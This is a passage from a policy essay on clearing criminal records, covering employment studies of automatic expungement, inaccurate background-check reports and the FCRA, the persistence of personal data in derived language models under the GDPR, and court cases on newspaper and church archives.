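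Chien would go further and make the government responsible for checking its own work. States would give people free access to their records and publish the eligibility rules in plain language and in a form that programs can run. They would audit samples of records for errors and offer an administrative process for complaints and corrections. Chien prefers this to relying on lawsuits, partly because state agencies often have legal immunity. A lawsuit also fixes only one person's record, while a fault in the program may affect thousands of people who don't know about it. The proposal's weakness is its cost, since the states with the worst data would have the most to audit and correct.

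### Whether a cleared record leads to a job

One of the main arguments for these laws was that they would improve employment, and the best-known evidence was a 22% rise in wages among people whose records were expunged in Michigan. But those people had chosen when to apply. Agan and colleagues linked court data from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax records to study people whose records disappeared without any request.

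They first checked whether people were less likely to work after being charged or convicted. Six years after a first felony conviction, the share of people with any wages was 13% to 26% below its earlier level, depending on the place. Even after a misdemeanour charge that did not lead to a conviction, it was 7% to 8% lower. Addiction or illness may explain some of the drop, and employers' reluctance probably explains some too. When Agan and colleagues surveyed people with hiring experience, half said they would reject an otherwise good candidate who had faced a misdemeanour drug charge within the past year, even without a conviction.

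The economists then examined three ways a record can stop appearing in background checks. Federal law bars background-check companies from reporting charges without a conviction after seven years, except for better-paid jobs. Maryland has a similar rule for convictions. The third was Pennsylvania's Clean Slate program. Employment did not improve on average in any of the three cases.

The Pennsylvania analysis used the state's original rule on fines and fees to compare two groups of people aged 18 to 25 who had only non-conviction charges. The state had sealed the first group's records in the first round, while the second group had the same kind of record but it stayed public because they owed the court money. If public records had been keeping people out of work, the first group's employment should have risen relative to the second's after the sealing, but it did not.

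The result is fairly precise. In a check reported in a 2025 online appendix, Agan and colleagues left out Philadelphia, where courts rarely charge such fees and almost everyone's record had been sealed. Among the remaining 38,000 people, the share with any wages rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to the unsealed group, with a margin of error that included zero and reached only about one point. Based on Chien's figures, about a third of restricted records may still have reached employers. Adjusting for that would raise the upper limit to perhaps 1.5 points, which is still small.

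A larger problem is that the sealing took place between June 2019 and June 2020, so the pandemic disrupted most of the period in which a benefit could have appeared. People who owe court fees may also have fared differently in that period from people who don't. The seven-year rules avoid the pandemic problem because their effects could appear over many years, and they produced the same result.

Gig work through online platforms was the exception. The share of people doing it more than doubled after the seven-year mark, though only from 0.3% to about 0.7%. Platforms often check an applicant's record but ask little about previous jobs, so the record may be the only obstacle. Oddly, the increase came mainly from people with convictions and was similar in Maryland and in states where companies could keep reporting them. Agan and colleagues suspect that some platforms ignore older convictions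 whatever the law requires, which would mean that part of the increase is due to platform policy.

They attribute the general result to "scarring". Someone loses a job because of a charge, the gap on her CV makes the next job harder to get, and she ends up in temporary work that doesn't lead to anything better. By the time the state removes the record, employers are reacting to her work history. Pennsylvania sealed records five or six years after the charge on average, but Agan and colleagues found no clear benefit even for charges about 18 months old. Employers also seem to care less about old records. Depending on the charge, only 15% to 25% of those surveyed would reject someone over a non-conviction from seven years earlier.

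*Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a US Census Bureau working paper, instead attributes most of the earnings gap between people with and without records to differences that existed before the record. If scarring is the main problem, states should clear records much sooner, ideally as soon as a case is dismissed. If most of the gap was there already, faster clearing would help less, and people would need training, treatment or other support. Both explanations could be partly true, and nobody has yet tested immediate sealing.

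The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published the study by Agan and colleagues in 2026. The Clean Slate Initiative helped fund the study and had reason to hope for a better result, but its *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* calls the research design strong. It also notes that the study covers only part of the earliest version of Pennsylvania's law. Sealing records may still help people rent a home or volunteer at a school, which tax records cannot show.

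### People who asked and people who did not

A second study helps explain why the Michigan result looked so much better. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) covers San Joaquin County, California, after voters approved Proposition 47 in 2014. The measure turned certain theft and drug felonies into misdemeanours and let people with old convictions have them reduced. A reduction is weaker than clearing because the misdemeanour stays on the record, but it removes the word "felony" from a background check.

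The county's public defender, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, filed thousands of petitions without waiting for anyone to ask. Staff worked through lists by offence and surname, so when a person's petition was filed had little to do with their circumstances. People who phoned to ask for a reduction went to the front of the queue. The office did not record who had phoned, but the researchers could make a good guess from the filing dates. If most people whose surnames began with M had their petitions filed in a certain few months, someone with that initial whose petition was filed earlier had probably asked.

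Among the 655 likely requesters, the share with any wages rose by 3.7 percentage points, or about 12%, from the year before the reduction to the year of the reduction. That share did not change detectably among the 4,967 people whose records the office reduced on its own initiative.

The timing suggests that the reduction did not cause most of the requesters' gains. Their employment had already begun to rise in the year before the reduction. A similar rise appeared among requesters whose convictions were more than seven years old, which California law already kept off many background checks. It seems people tend to ask for help with their record when they are getting back into work anyway. The same problem made Michigan's 22% hard to interpret, and it makes it less likely that the set-aside itself had a large effect.

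The contrast between the two groups is less sharp than it first appears, however, because people who had not asked may also have benefited moderately. For them, the researchers could rule out only gains above 3.6 points in the year of the reduction, barely below the requesters' 3.7. People convicted within the previous four years also showed signs of gains, as the scarring explanation would predict, but the sample contained few of them. Gig work rose here too, from 0.2% to about 0.6%.

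One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that people did not know about the change. If the woman believes that employers will still see a felony, she may not apply for a better job. To test this, Agan and colleagues randomly chose 4,610 of 8,969 people who had received a reduction to be told about it. From June 2019 to May 2020, the public defender's office tried to reach them by phone, letter, email and text message. Up to 2021, employment was no higher in this group than among the rest. The researchers conclude that lack of awareness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

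The experiment is a fairly weak test of that idea. Staff confirmed contact with only about a quarter of the people they were supposed to tell, although others may have read the letter without replying. If the news raised employment by four percentage points among that quarter, employment in the whole group would rise by only one point, which would be easy to miss. The pandemic also began while the messages were going out. Agan and colleagues published the San Joaquin study in *American Economic Review: Insights* in September 2024.

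### Removing information from a chatbot without a request

An AI company could also act without waiting to be asked, for example by stopping its chatbot from mentioning private individuals' minor convictions after a certain number of years. This would protect the woman even if she never learned what the chatbot told landlords. But the company would have worse data than Connecticut. A court database usually has a field for the outcome of a case, while a chatbot's filter would have to infer from scattered text who is a private individual, how old the conviction is and whether a court has cleared it. Its mistakes would expose some private individuals' convictions and hide those of some candidates for office.

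Testers could run an audit like Chien's by assembling a sample of people whose convictions the rule should hide, asking the chatbot about them before and after the rule takes effect, and publishing the results. They should add a second sample of people whose convictions ought to stay visible, to check for excessive removal, which Chien's data could not show. Notifying people would be harder, because the company may not know how to reach them. A private lookup like Colorado's would avoid this problem but would require people to prove who they are.

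The employment studies also suggest that timing matters, although a job market is only a loose guide to chatbots. A landlord who rejected the woman in March is unlikely to call her back in September, even if the chatbot's answer has changed by then. A provider that uses a temporary filter until its next retraining should therefore have it in place within days.

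## Background-check companies and the copies that survive clearing

American landlords usually check an applicant's past by buying a report from a background-check company rather than asking a court. The company may have copied the court's records years before they were cleared. A clearing order binds the court and the police, but its effect on the report depends on where the company gets its data and how often it checks for changes.

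### From the courthouse to the landlord

Suppose a Pennsylvania court convicted a woman of a minor theft in 2012. A clerk entered the case in the courts' computer system, and a data wholesaler copied it through its subscription to the state's bulk court data. A background-check company bought the wholesaler's file. When the woman applied for a flat, a tenant-screening firm with no court records of its own bought a report from the background-check company and sold it to the landlord. Four organisations outside government then had a record of the theft.

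In 2024 the court expunged the case. *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, notes that Pennsylvania's court office regularly sends its bulk subscribers lists of expunged cases, which their contracts require them to delete. So the wholesaler should delete the theft record. But the background-check company has no contract with the court, and it learns of the expungement only if the wholesaler passes on the list or when it next buys a fresh file. If the record passes through three companies that each refresh their files once a quarter, it can stay on sale for up to nine months, even if all three keep to their schedules.

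A deleted entry can also come back. A company that removes the theft in March may buy an older file that still lists it from another vendor in June. The landlord still has the original report, and the woman may not know which companies to write to. The CFPB warned that a correction at one company may not carry over to the hundreds of others, or to the firms that sell them data. California has built a platform that sends one deletion request to every registered data broker, but elsewhere she has to contact each one. These gaps may explain some of the restricted charges that Chien found on about 2% of checks in states with automatic clearing, although others came from the courts' own websites.

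### What private reports get wrong

Cleared records are only one problem with these reports. Robert Stewart and Sarah Lageson, who also co-wrote *Chasing a Clean Slate*, compared three reports on each of 101 people in New Jersey for *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024). According to Accurso, in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*, legal aid organisations had referred these people to the study, and all of them had faced at least one criminal charge.

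One report was the official state record, which the state ties to a person by fingerprints. Another came from the kind of background-check company that employers use, which federal law regulates. The last came from a "people search" website, which sells personal details to almost anyone and falls outside that law. The researchers also reviewed the records with participants in interviews. They counted a false positive when a private report listed a charge that was not in the state record, and a false negative when a private report omitted a charge that was in the state record.

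| Result | Regulated background check | People-search website |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missing, out of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Charges listed that the state report lacks | 472 (42% of those listed) | 715 (73% of those listed) |

More people had at least one false charge on the regulated checks than on the people-search sites, but a charge on a regulated check was much more likely to be correct.

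Most of the trouble comes from how private companies match court cases to people. They don't have the fingerprints, so they rely on name, alias and date of birth. One man's official record contained two drug felonies, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated check added 78 charges, including armed robbery, burglary and arson. In Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, Stewart describes how such a mix-up can start. A participant with two old drug convictions had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a very long record, and that man's charges were attributed to the participant for decades.

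Even fairly strict matching can fail. Another participant lost a job over a stranger's conviction for assaulting a police officer. The two men had the same name and birthday, and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers matched. Such errors probably affect Hispanic, Black and Asian Americans more, since the CFPB has warned that people in these groups share surnames more often.

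Missing outcomes are another cause. A woman faced attempted murder charges after a minor collision with a police officer's car. The judge dismissed the charges, but her regulated check still listed two counts. As Accurso points out, a charge without an outcome looks like an open case, and even an employer who would forgive an old conviction may not want to wait for a trial.

None of these figures measures how often companies report cleared records. A false positive could be a cleared theft that stayed in a company's files, but it could also be another person's arson wrongly included in the report, which would remain even if the state cleared every eligible record. Some of the missing charges counted as false negatives had probably passed the seven-year limit on reporting charges without a conviction, so the regulated company was right to leave them out.

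The sample is small, comes from one state and may include people who sought legal aid because their records were already causing trouble. The comparison also treats the state's records as correct, which they sometimes aren't. So 60% is not an estimate for job applicants in general. Still, the results make these reports hard to trust, even for employers. Accurso describes a Boston home-care company that hired a man without finding his six felonies. The employee murdered a disabled man and the man's grandmother, and the estate won $26.5 million. A check that misses half of the official charges is weak protection against such a hire. The files also contain too many strangers' crimes to serve as a backup archive for people worried about the historical record.

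### What the companies owe the people they report on

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs companies that sell reports for decisions about credit, jobs or housing. They must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so a mistake is a violation only if the company lacked sensible ways of preventing it. People-search sites generally stay outside the Act by telling customers not to use their reports for such decisions. These sites don't need consent from the people they report on, and they have no common procedure for objections.

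The CFPB argued in 2024 that reporting an expunged theft is inaccurate, even though a court did convict the woman, because the entry presents the conviction as part of her public record when it no longer is. In the CFPB's view, if the landlord could no longer have obtained the record from the government office that keeps it, the company needed a procedure for leaving it out. The company could collect fresh data for every report, check its stored data against current court files, or get lists of expunged cases from courts that produce them. The FCRA itself requires companies to prevent items deleted after a dispute from reappearing, and the CFPB took this to include items that a vendor supplies again.

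The same opinion addressed the seven-year limit on reporting charges that did not lead to a conviction. Some companies had been counting the seven years from the dismissal instead of the charge, so a charge stayed on reports longer when the court took longer to dismiss it.

The woman can sue under the FCRA. If the company was negligent, she can recover her actual losses, costs and reasonable lawyer's fees. If it broke the law wilfully, she can claim up to $1,000 per violation in place of actual losses, and the court may add punitive damages. Federal and state authorities can also enforce the law. She has an advantage over Michigan's petitioners because a lawyer can take a strong case and expect the company to pay the fees.

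A recent case concerned the duty to pass corrections along. Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company* (2026) describes a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed in July against a reseller, a company that builds its reports from other companies' data. The FTC alleged that the reseller listed single convictions or evictions several times and did not forward certain disputes to the companies that had supplied the data. It also alleged that, when some applicants' corrections did not change their overall screening result, the reseller told them it had notified their landlords of the update but sent the landlords a notice that did not mention any change. The reseller agreed to pay $2.25 million without admitting or denying the allegations, subject to court approval.

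### What became of the federal guidance

The CFPB withdrew its 2024 opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The agency's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes a 2021 opinion in which it had told companies not to match records to people by name alone. In a Federal Register (2025) notice, the agency said it would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. The withdrawals were "not necessarily final", but the agency did not intend to prioritise enforcing the old guidance during its review.

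The FCRA itself has not changed. NCLC (2025), an article by the National Consumer Law Center for lawyers who bring these suits, argues that courts can still adopt the opinion's reasoning, because withdrawing a document does not change the analysis in it. That seems right, since the notice did not single out the opinion on background checks, though it said many of the withdrawn documents went beyond the law and criticised a 2023 opinion on fees that banks charge for account information. In practice, the withdrawal probably hurts the woman's claim for damages. A company acts wilfully if it goes against "authoritative guidance" from an agency, and while the opinion was in force she could point to a federal document that explicitly mentioned expunged records. For a report sold today, she would have to rely on the statute, court decisions and earlier enforcement cases.

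Some senators tried to reverse the withdrawal through a resolution. Their fact sheet, the Senate Banking Committee's *Support S.J. Res. 133*, argued that the withdrawal signals to careless companies that they have leeway. On 13 May 2026 the Senate refused by voice vote to take up the resolution (Congressional Record, 2026). It is unclear whether more cleared records have appeared on reports since the withdrawal.

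States may also have less room to fill the gap. A 2022 CFPB rule listed arrest records among the credit reporting subjects that states could regulate. In *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the agency confirmed that it had withdrawn that rule and took the position that the FCRA generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. If a state orders background-check companies to delete cleared records, they will probably cite this position in court, though the judge need not accept it.

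That leaves much of the work to private lawsuits. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes. Most of those disputes probably concern debts rather than convictions.

### Models in the dark

Language models also pass from company to company and can carry what they have learned about people with them. Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages that mention the woman's theft and lets others download it. A software company trains it further on rental documents and sells the result to letting agents. Another firm compresses the letting agents' version so that it runs on a laptop. Both later models start from the developer's parameters, and training on rental documents is not designed to remove facts about the woman, so the link between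 her name and the theft may well survive in both. Compression discards detail and could also weaken the link, so someone would have to test each model to find out.

*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for derived models, which are models made from an earlier model. The phrase is adapted from a Persian expression, "army in the dark", for contributors whom nobody sees or credits. Companies in a chain of these models usually know little about anyone beyond their immediate supplier and customers. The person whose data are in the models knows even less, and may think that one company built the letting agents' software from scratch.

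Her request therefore reaches an arbitrary point in the chain. If she writes to the developer, it may remove the theft from its own model, but the models used by the letting agents and the laptop user will still contain it. If she writes to the software company, it can change the version it sells, but not the developer's model or that model's other descendants. Some models also keep learning after release, with each version inheriting from the last, so one request may require changes to a whole series of versions.

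*Models in the dark* surveys research and regulators' guidance. It gives good reasons to expect personal data to pass into derived models, but it does not measure how often a given person's details survive there, so there is no figure to compare with Lageson and Stewart's 60%.

### Telling everyone who has a copy

The GDPR has two rules about informing others after an erasure. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The woman can also ask who those recipients are. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers using the data that she has asked for it to be erased. Graßhoff and colleagues work out what this means for three ways of supplying a model.

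| How the developer supplies the model | Duty to inform others | Whom a corrected version reaches |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own computers | None, as nobody else has the model | Everyone who uses the service |
| As a file for selected customers | Article 19 | Customers who install it |
| As a public download | Article 17(2) | Anyone who chooses to download it |

Article 17(2) covers erasure but not correction, so a person falsely described as a thief in a public model's output may do better to ask the developer to erase the claim than to correct it.

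Both articles mainly require the developer to inform people, which can be awkward for models. Pennsylvania's list works because a wholesaler already has a row for the theft and can find it by case number. A company that has licensed a model has no such row and may never have known that the model could mention the woman. A notice asking the company to make the model forget her theft would reveal the theft to the company. Sending a corrected model avoids this. CNIL expects developers who supply a model to selected customers to send them the corrected version and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use only that version.

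A duty to pass on removals looks most practical for hosted models, which run on the provider's own computers. Replacing a hosted model changes the answers for every user at once. Many businesses build on hosted models, and some have the provider train a custom version for them. The provider could keep a register of these custom models, put a temporary filter in front of all of them within days, and retire the old versions by a fixed date. It could not retrieve answers that a landlord has already saved, or change a rival's model that was trained on its output.

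Pennsylvania's contracts are a reasonable template for licensed models, with one addition. Customers would have to install corrected versions by a deadline and stop using old ones. The added term would require them to put the same duties in their contracts with anyone who gets the model from them. Without it, the duties would bind only the first customer, as happened with the wholesaler. Graßhoff and colleagues worry about the network traffic, since model files run to many gigabytes, but retraining is probably a bigger burden if developers group removals into an update every few months. A customer that has trained the model further must repeat that training on the corrected version and test the result, and it will be tempted to put this off.

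Companies should also pass requests back to the model's developer. The woman is most likely to complain to the company whose chatbot she has seen, which may be running someone else's model. Articles 17(2) and 19 do not require that company to forward her request to the developer. The FCRA does require resellers to forward certain disputes to their suppliers, one of the duties the FTC accused the tenant-screening company of neglecting. A similar rule for AI companies would spare her from working out the supply chain herself.

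### What nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can no longer control the copies. Llama, Meta's family of public models, has been downloaded more than a billion times. Far fewer people and organizations must hold copies, since one company's servers may download the same file repeatedly, but nobody has a list of them. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that public models could include an update mechanism like those in ordinary software. This would help with cooperative users, but others could switch it off or keep using a copy made before the update.

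The developer can still publish a corrected version, mark the old one as withdrawn and ask the main download sites to stop offering it. It can also write to the companies that run public models for many customers. If a few of these companies handle most of the use, informing them would help a good deal and seems to fall within the "reasonable steps" required by Article 17(2).

A corrected version can even increase the privacy risk. Studies that Graßhoff and colleagues cite found that someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may be able to work out whose data was removed and, in some cases, reconstruct it. At least one of those studies concerned simple models, so the risk for large chatbots is less certain. The provider of a hosted model can limit the danger by shutting down the old version, but if the weights are public, anyone can keep both versions and compare them indefinitely.

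The developer of a public model can therefore help the woman mostly before release, by removing pages about private people's old convictions from the training data and testing what the model still produces about those people. It could also accept requests for a period before release, but few people would know to make one, and the woman would have to ask about a model she has never seen.

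## Newspaper archives and the claim that clearing a record rewrites the past

An American newspaper can leave its report of a theft online after a court has expunged the conviction, but a background-check company that sells the same information may be breaking federal law. Newspapers get more freedom because their stories are usually true, and because readers and researchers expect an archive to stay as the paper published it. European courts value archives too, but they have made at least one newspaper remove a name from a true story. Both approaches matter for language models, which learn from old news stories and can lead people to them.

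### An arrest that the law treats as never having happened

On 20 August 2010, police searched Lorraine Martin's house in Connecticut on suspicion that a drug ring operated there. They found marijuana, scales and plastic bags, and arrested Martin and her two sons. Within a week, three Hearst newspapers and the website of News 12 had reported the arrests. Prosecutors later dropped the case against her. A Connecticut statute then required the police, courts and prosecutors to erase their records of the case, and "deemed" Martin never to have been arrested, so she could deny the arrest under oath. She asked the news companies to take down their stories. When they refused, she sued them for libel and related wrongs.

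In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), Martin admitted that the stories had been accurate in 2010 but argued that the erasure had since made them false, because a website cannot truthfully report an arrest that legally never happened. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, rejected this argument.

The judges' answer rested largely on the word "deemed". A legislature deems something to be so when it wants certain legal consequences to follow whether or not the thing is true. Here, prosecutors could not use the erased records in a later trial, a judge could not lengthen a later sentence because of the arrest, and Martin could swear that it had not happened. None of these consequences requires anyone else to believe that she was never arrested. The statute also gave instructions only to courts and law enforcement, and even in the courts some records remained,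 since court reporters could keep their transcripts. If Martin had sued for false arrest, a judge could have released the erased records to the people she was suing, which would make little sense if the statute meant that the arrest had never happened.

Martin also argued that the stories misled readers by leaving out how the case ended. Courts accept that true statements can defame someone if they leave out enough of the facts. The judges cited a Tennessee newspaper which reported that a woman had found her husband at another woman's home and had shot at them both. It left out that the other woman's husband and several neighbours were there, that they were all talking in the living room, and that the shooting was an accident. Readers would naturally assume an affair. But the judges thought the reports about Martin implied nothing false, because reasonable readers know that police arrest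 some innocent people and that prosecutors sometimes drop charges.

Many readers know this and still hold an arrest against the person, as the hiring survey by Agan and colleagues found. The ruling settles whether the stories are false but leaves open how much harm they do, and libel law gives no remedy for harm caused by a true statement.

New Jersey's highest court dealt with a harder case in 2011. During a primary election for the state senate, a candidate's opponents distributed thousands of flyers about a man he had once employed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is It Libel to Say Someone Was Convicted of a Crime* (2011) quotes them calling the man, known as G.D., "a DRUG DEALER who went to JAIL for FIVE YEARS". A court had expunged his conviction, and he sued. The privacy group EPIC filed a brief supporting him. EPIC's *G.D. v. Kenny* summarises its argument that expungement is a judge's finding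 about what is fair and that others should respect it however technology changes.

In *G.D. v. Bernard Kenny and The Hudson County Democratic Organization, Inc* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that truth was still a defence. The judges reasoned that expungement allows a person to misstate his own past but does not require others who know the truth to keep quiet. Nobody has to remove the case from a newspaper archive, a bound volume of law reports or a private diary. Courts in Oregon and Massachusetts had already interpreted their states' laws similarly.

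The flyers were a new publication aimed at voters, whereas Hearst had only kept its old stories available. A chatbot that mentions a conviction is more like the flyers because it produces a new statement each time someone asks.

In *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet*, law professor Goldman points out that the Second Circuit relied entirely on the limited scope of Connecticut's erasure statute and never discussed the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press. Goldman argues that extending such a law to outside publishers would certainly violate the amendment. That is probably right for accurate reports of arrests and trials, so in the United States these stories will stay up unless the newspapers decide otherwise.

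The CFPB's withdrawn opinion that listing an expunged conviction makes a background report inaccurate need not conflict with these rulings, because a background report describes a person's public record now, while a dated news story describes what happened on a particular day.

### A driver's name in *Le Soir*

In Europe, a newspaper can be required to change a story even if it is true. In 1994 the Belgian daily *Le Soir* printed an article that dealt partly with a car crash in which two people died and three were injured, and it gave the driver's full name. The driver, known in the case as G., was later convicted, served the sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, *Le Soir* added the article to its online archive in 2008. Anyone who entered G.'s name in a search engine could then easily find it.

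In 2013, a Belgian court ordered the newspaper to anonymise the online version, and two higher courts upheld the order. Patrick Hurbain, the publisher, then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU's courts. A panel of its judges rejected the complaint in 2021. Hurbain took the case to the Grand Chamber, which hears the most important disputes, and lost again in July 2023. The vote was 12 to 5 (Tomlinson 2023, *Case Law Strasbourg Hurbain v Belgium*).

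In *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), the majority at the European Court of Human Rights set out seven criteria for deciding whether someone can make a publisher alter an online archive.

| Criterion | The driver's case |
|---|---|
| Nature of the archived information | An accurate, lawful report of a fatal crash |
| Time since the events and since publication | 19 years from the article to the first Belgian order |
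| Present interest of the information | No topical, historical or scientific interest |
| How well known the person is, and their conduct since the events | Not well known, and rehabilitated |
| Harm from continued availability online | A "virtual criminal record" |
| Accessibility of the information in the archive | No restrictions, and easy to find by name |
| Effect of the measure on freedom of expression, especially press freedom | No excessive burden on the publisher |

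The majority started from the integrity of press archives and looked for reasons to depart from it. Newspapers have to weigh the interests involved only when someone makes a request, so the judgment does not oblige them to review decades of old stories.

The Grand Chamber decided only that the Belgian courts had balanced the interests acceptably. It did not order the anonymisation itself, so a court in another country might refuse a similar request without breaching the Convention. The facts also favoured G. about as strongly as they could in a case with two deaths, because he was a private person, the crash was old, and the article added nothing to any current debate. A minister with the same conviction would have a much weaker case under the fourth criterion and probably the third.

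Judge Ranzoni wrote the dissent, which four colleagues joined. They gave more weight to keeping press archives intact and thought the Belgian courts should have looked harder at less intrusive remedies, especially delisting, in which a search engine stops showing a page in searches for a person's name but the page stays online. Media Defence, a group that helps journalists with legal cases, also objects in *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium*, calling the ruling an unnecessary extension of a right that the EU's Court of Justice originally created for search engines. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, defends the result as a fair balance.

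Delisting would have kept the article complete for anyone researching the crash. But G. would have had to ask each search engine separately, and searches on the newspaper's own website would still have found the article under his name. Removing his name from the text solved both problems. It also means that a developer who later trains a language model on that page will not be training it on G.'s name, a benefit the Belgian judges had no reason to consider in 2013.

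The American and European judges did not really disagree about history, because they considered different questions. The Second Circuit asked whether the stories about Martin had become false. In Strasbourg, where nobody doubted that the article about G. was accurate, the judges asked whether the public still needed his name in it. A country can accept both the American answer about truth and the European answer about names, although the First Amendment would probably stop an American court from acting on the European one.

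### Newsrooms that reconsider old stories

Some American newsrooms now voluntarily reconsider old stories, which no court could make them do. *The Boston Globe* launched its Fresh Start programme for this purpose in January 2021. In Nieman Reports' *With Fresh Start, the Boston Globe Weighs News Value of Older Articles*, the newsroom explains that people had written in for years to say that a single minor story topped the search results for their name and kept them from jobs, education and relationships. After the protests over George Floyd's murder, the *Globe* also concluded that unequal policing had probably made its own crime coverage unequal.

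People who appear in a *Globe* story apply through an online form, explaining what they want and why, and a committee of ten journalists considers each case. According to The Boston Globe's *Globe's Fresh Start initiative* (2021), applicants can ask about any crime, but the newspaper expected to act mostly on minor and older ones. It gives priority to cases at least a year old. Newser's *Newspaper to Take Appeals on Old Coverage* adds that organisations cannot apply and that the *Globe* is more reluctant to change stories about major crimes or public figures.

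Without deleting a story, the committee can add an update (such as the fact that prosecutors dropped the charges), make the story harder to find through Google, or remove the person's name, as in G.'s case. An update would have answered Martin's complaint about the missing ending, but it would have left the arrest next to her name. Hiding the page from search engines helps when a landlord only looks up the name, but readers can still find the full story on the *Globe*'s own site.

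Cleveland.com, an Ohio news site, began taking similar requests in 2018, but it refuses them for stories about violence, felony sex crimes or corruption. The Christian Science Monitor's *Papers rethink past crime reporting* describes some of the people whose names the site has removed, including people who had defaced a military monument, taken scrap metal, or stolen drugs from a health-care employer. The drug theft is a closer call than the others, since a future health-care employer might have good reason to want to know about it.

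The *Monitor* also reports that 15 people wrote to the *Globe* in the last week of January 2021, soon after the launch. That is few for a large city newspaper with a long online archive. There are few figures on how many requests either newsroom has granted, so outsiders can't tell whether people in similar situations get similar results.

Deborah Dwyer, a fellow at the Missouri School of Journalism, worried that some people would not know to apply. As Newser relays it, she contrasted a white lawyer who knows to contact the paper with a Black teenager who committed the same crime but may not read the *Globe*. This is especially awkward for a programme that aims to correct racial inequality. Michigan's petitions had the same problem. The Reynolds Journalism Institute calls accepting requests a good start but argues that newsrooms will need broader approaches. A newsroom could, for instance,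 stop naming people in stories about minor crimes, or remove the names automatically after some years. The second option would need reliable data on case outcomes, which Connecticut and Pennsylvania have struggled to assemble.

The *Globe* answers the charge of erasing history by arguing that a fresh start is often worth more than the historic value of keeping a story "widely accessible". The argument depends mostly on those last two words, because a story can survive without being the first thing a stranger learns about someone. Journalists are well placed to judge whether a story still matters, and the ten committee members can disagree with one another before the committee acts. But they are deciding about their own newspaper's work, and readers will usually never know that a name was there.

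### The baptism register in Ghent

The EU's Court of Justice is now considering a case about a true record that is older than *Le Soir*'s website and much less public. In June 1955, a Catholic parish in Ghent baptised a boy known in the case as JM. In March 2021 he asked the diocese to delete every reference to him. *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the diocese drew a line through his details, left them legible, and noted that he had left the Church. JM complained to Belgium's data-protection authority, which ordered the diocese in December 2023 to erase his details.

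The diocese appealed, and the Brussels court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. The Belgian Data Protection Authority writes in *According to the BE DPA a baptized person has the right* that one reason was that authorities in other countries had decided similar cases differently. France's highest administrative court ruled in February 2024 that a note in the margin was enough, according to the French government's website Service-Public. The court found that the Church's interest in keeping the entry outweighed the applicant's moral interest in removing it.

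Laila Medina, one of the advocates general who advise the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion on 1 October 2026. The Court's press release, *Abogada General Medina* (2026), summarises her reasoning. The GDPR applies because even a handwritten register is an organised set of personal data. The diocese could lawfully keep JM's entry without his consent until he objected. After that, it needed compelling reasons that outweighed his interests. Preventing a second baptism could be such a reason, since the Church allows only one, but a national court has to check whether keeping JM's name is necessary to prevent one and how much a refusal would affect him.

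An organisation may therefore have to erase a record that is accurate and that it has held lawfully for 65 years. *So argumentieren die EuGH-Schlussanträge zum Löschen im Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026), a German analysis of the opinion, explains that a claim that data are unlawful concerns whether the organisation had a legal basis for holding them in the past, while an objection applies from the day the person makes it. Accuracy is a factor in the weighing but does not settle it, and the Strasbourg judges took the same approach to G.'s crash.

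If the balancing of interests goes against the diocese, it could still try to use the exception for archives. Medina reads this exception fairly strictly, requiring that archiving serve society as a whole, rest on a legal duty to keep the records, and give public authorities or the public some kind of access. Historical research mainly means work by academic and similar bodies. If no exception applies, crossing out a name but leaving it legible does not count as erasure. The diocese would have to make JM unidentifiable, but it could leave the page in the book and keep the information that a baptism took place in that parish on that day.

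The opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun deliberating when Medina delivered it. InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026) reports that they should rule in 2027.

A month before the opinion, COMECE, the commission of the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, had made the case for keeping registers intact. Its *Erasure from baptismal registers* (2026) argues that a register is a record of events rather than a list of members, so leaving the Church does not make an entry wrong. Each entry also names at least five other people: the parents, the godparents and the minister who performed the baptism. COMECE thinks it makes little sense to list godparents without the child. It also compares baptism to citizenship, because someone who changes nationality cannot make their former country destroy the evidence that they were once a citizen.

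Its most persuasive examples are of church records being used outside the Church. Irish officials accept a baptism certificate as evidence when they register an old birth that nobody recorded at the time, which can decide whether a grandchild gets citizenship. In Poland, church registers are used in place of civil records destroyed in the Second World War. In Belgium during the same war, a group of Jewish children escaped deportation because registers showed they had been baptised. But records also did harm in that war. Dutch population registers listed people's religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

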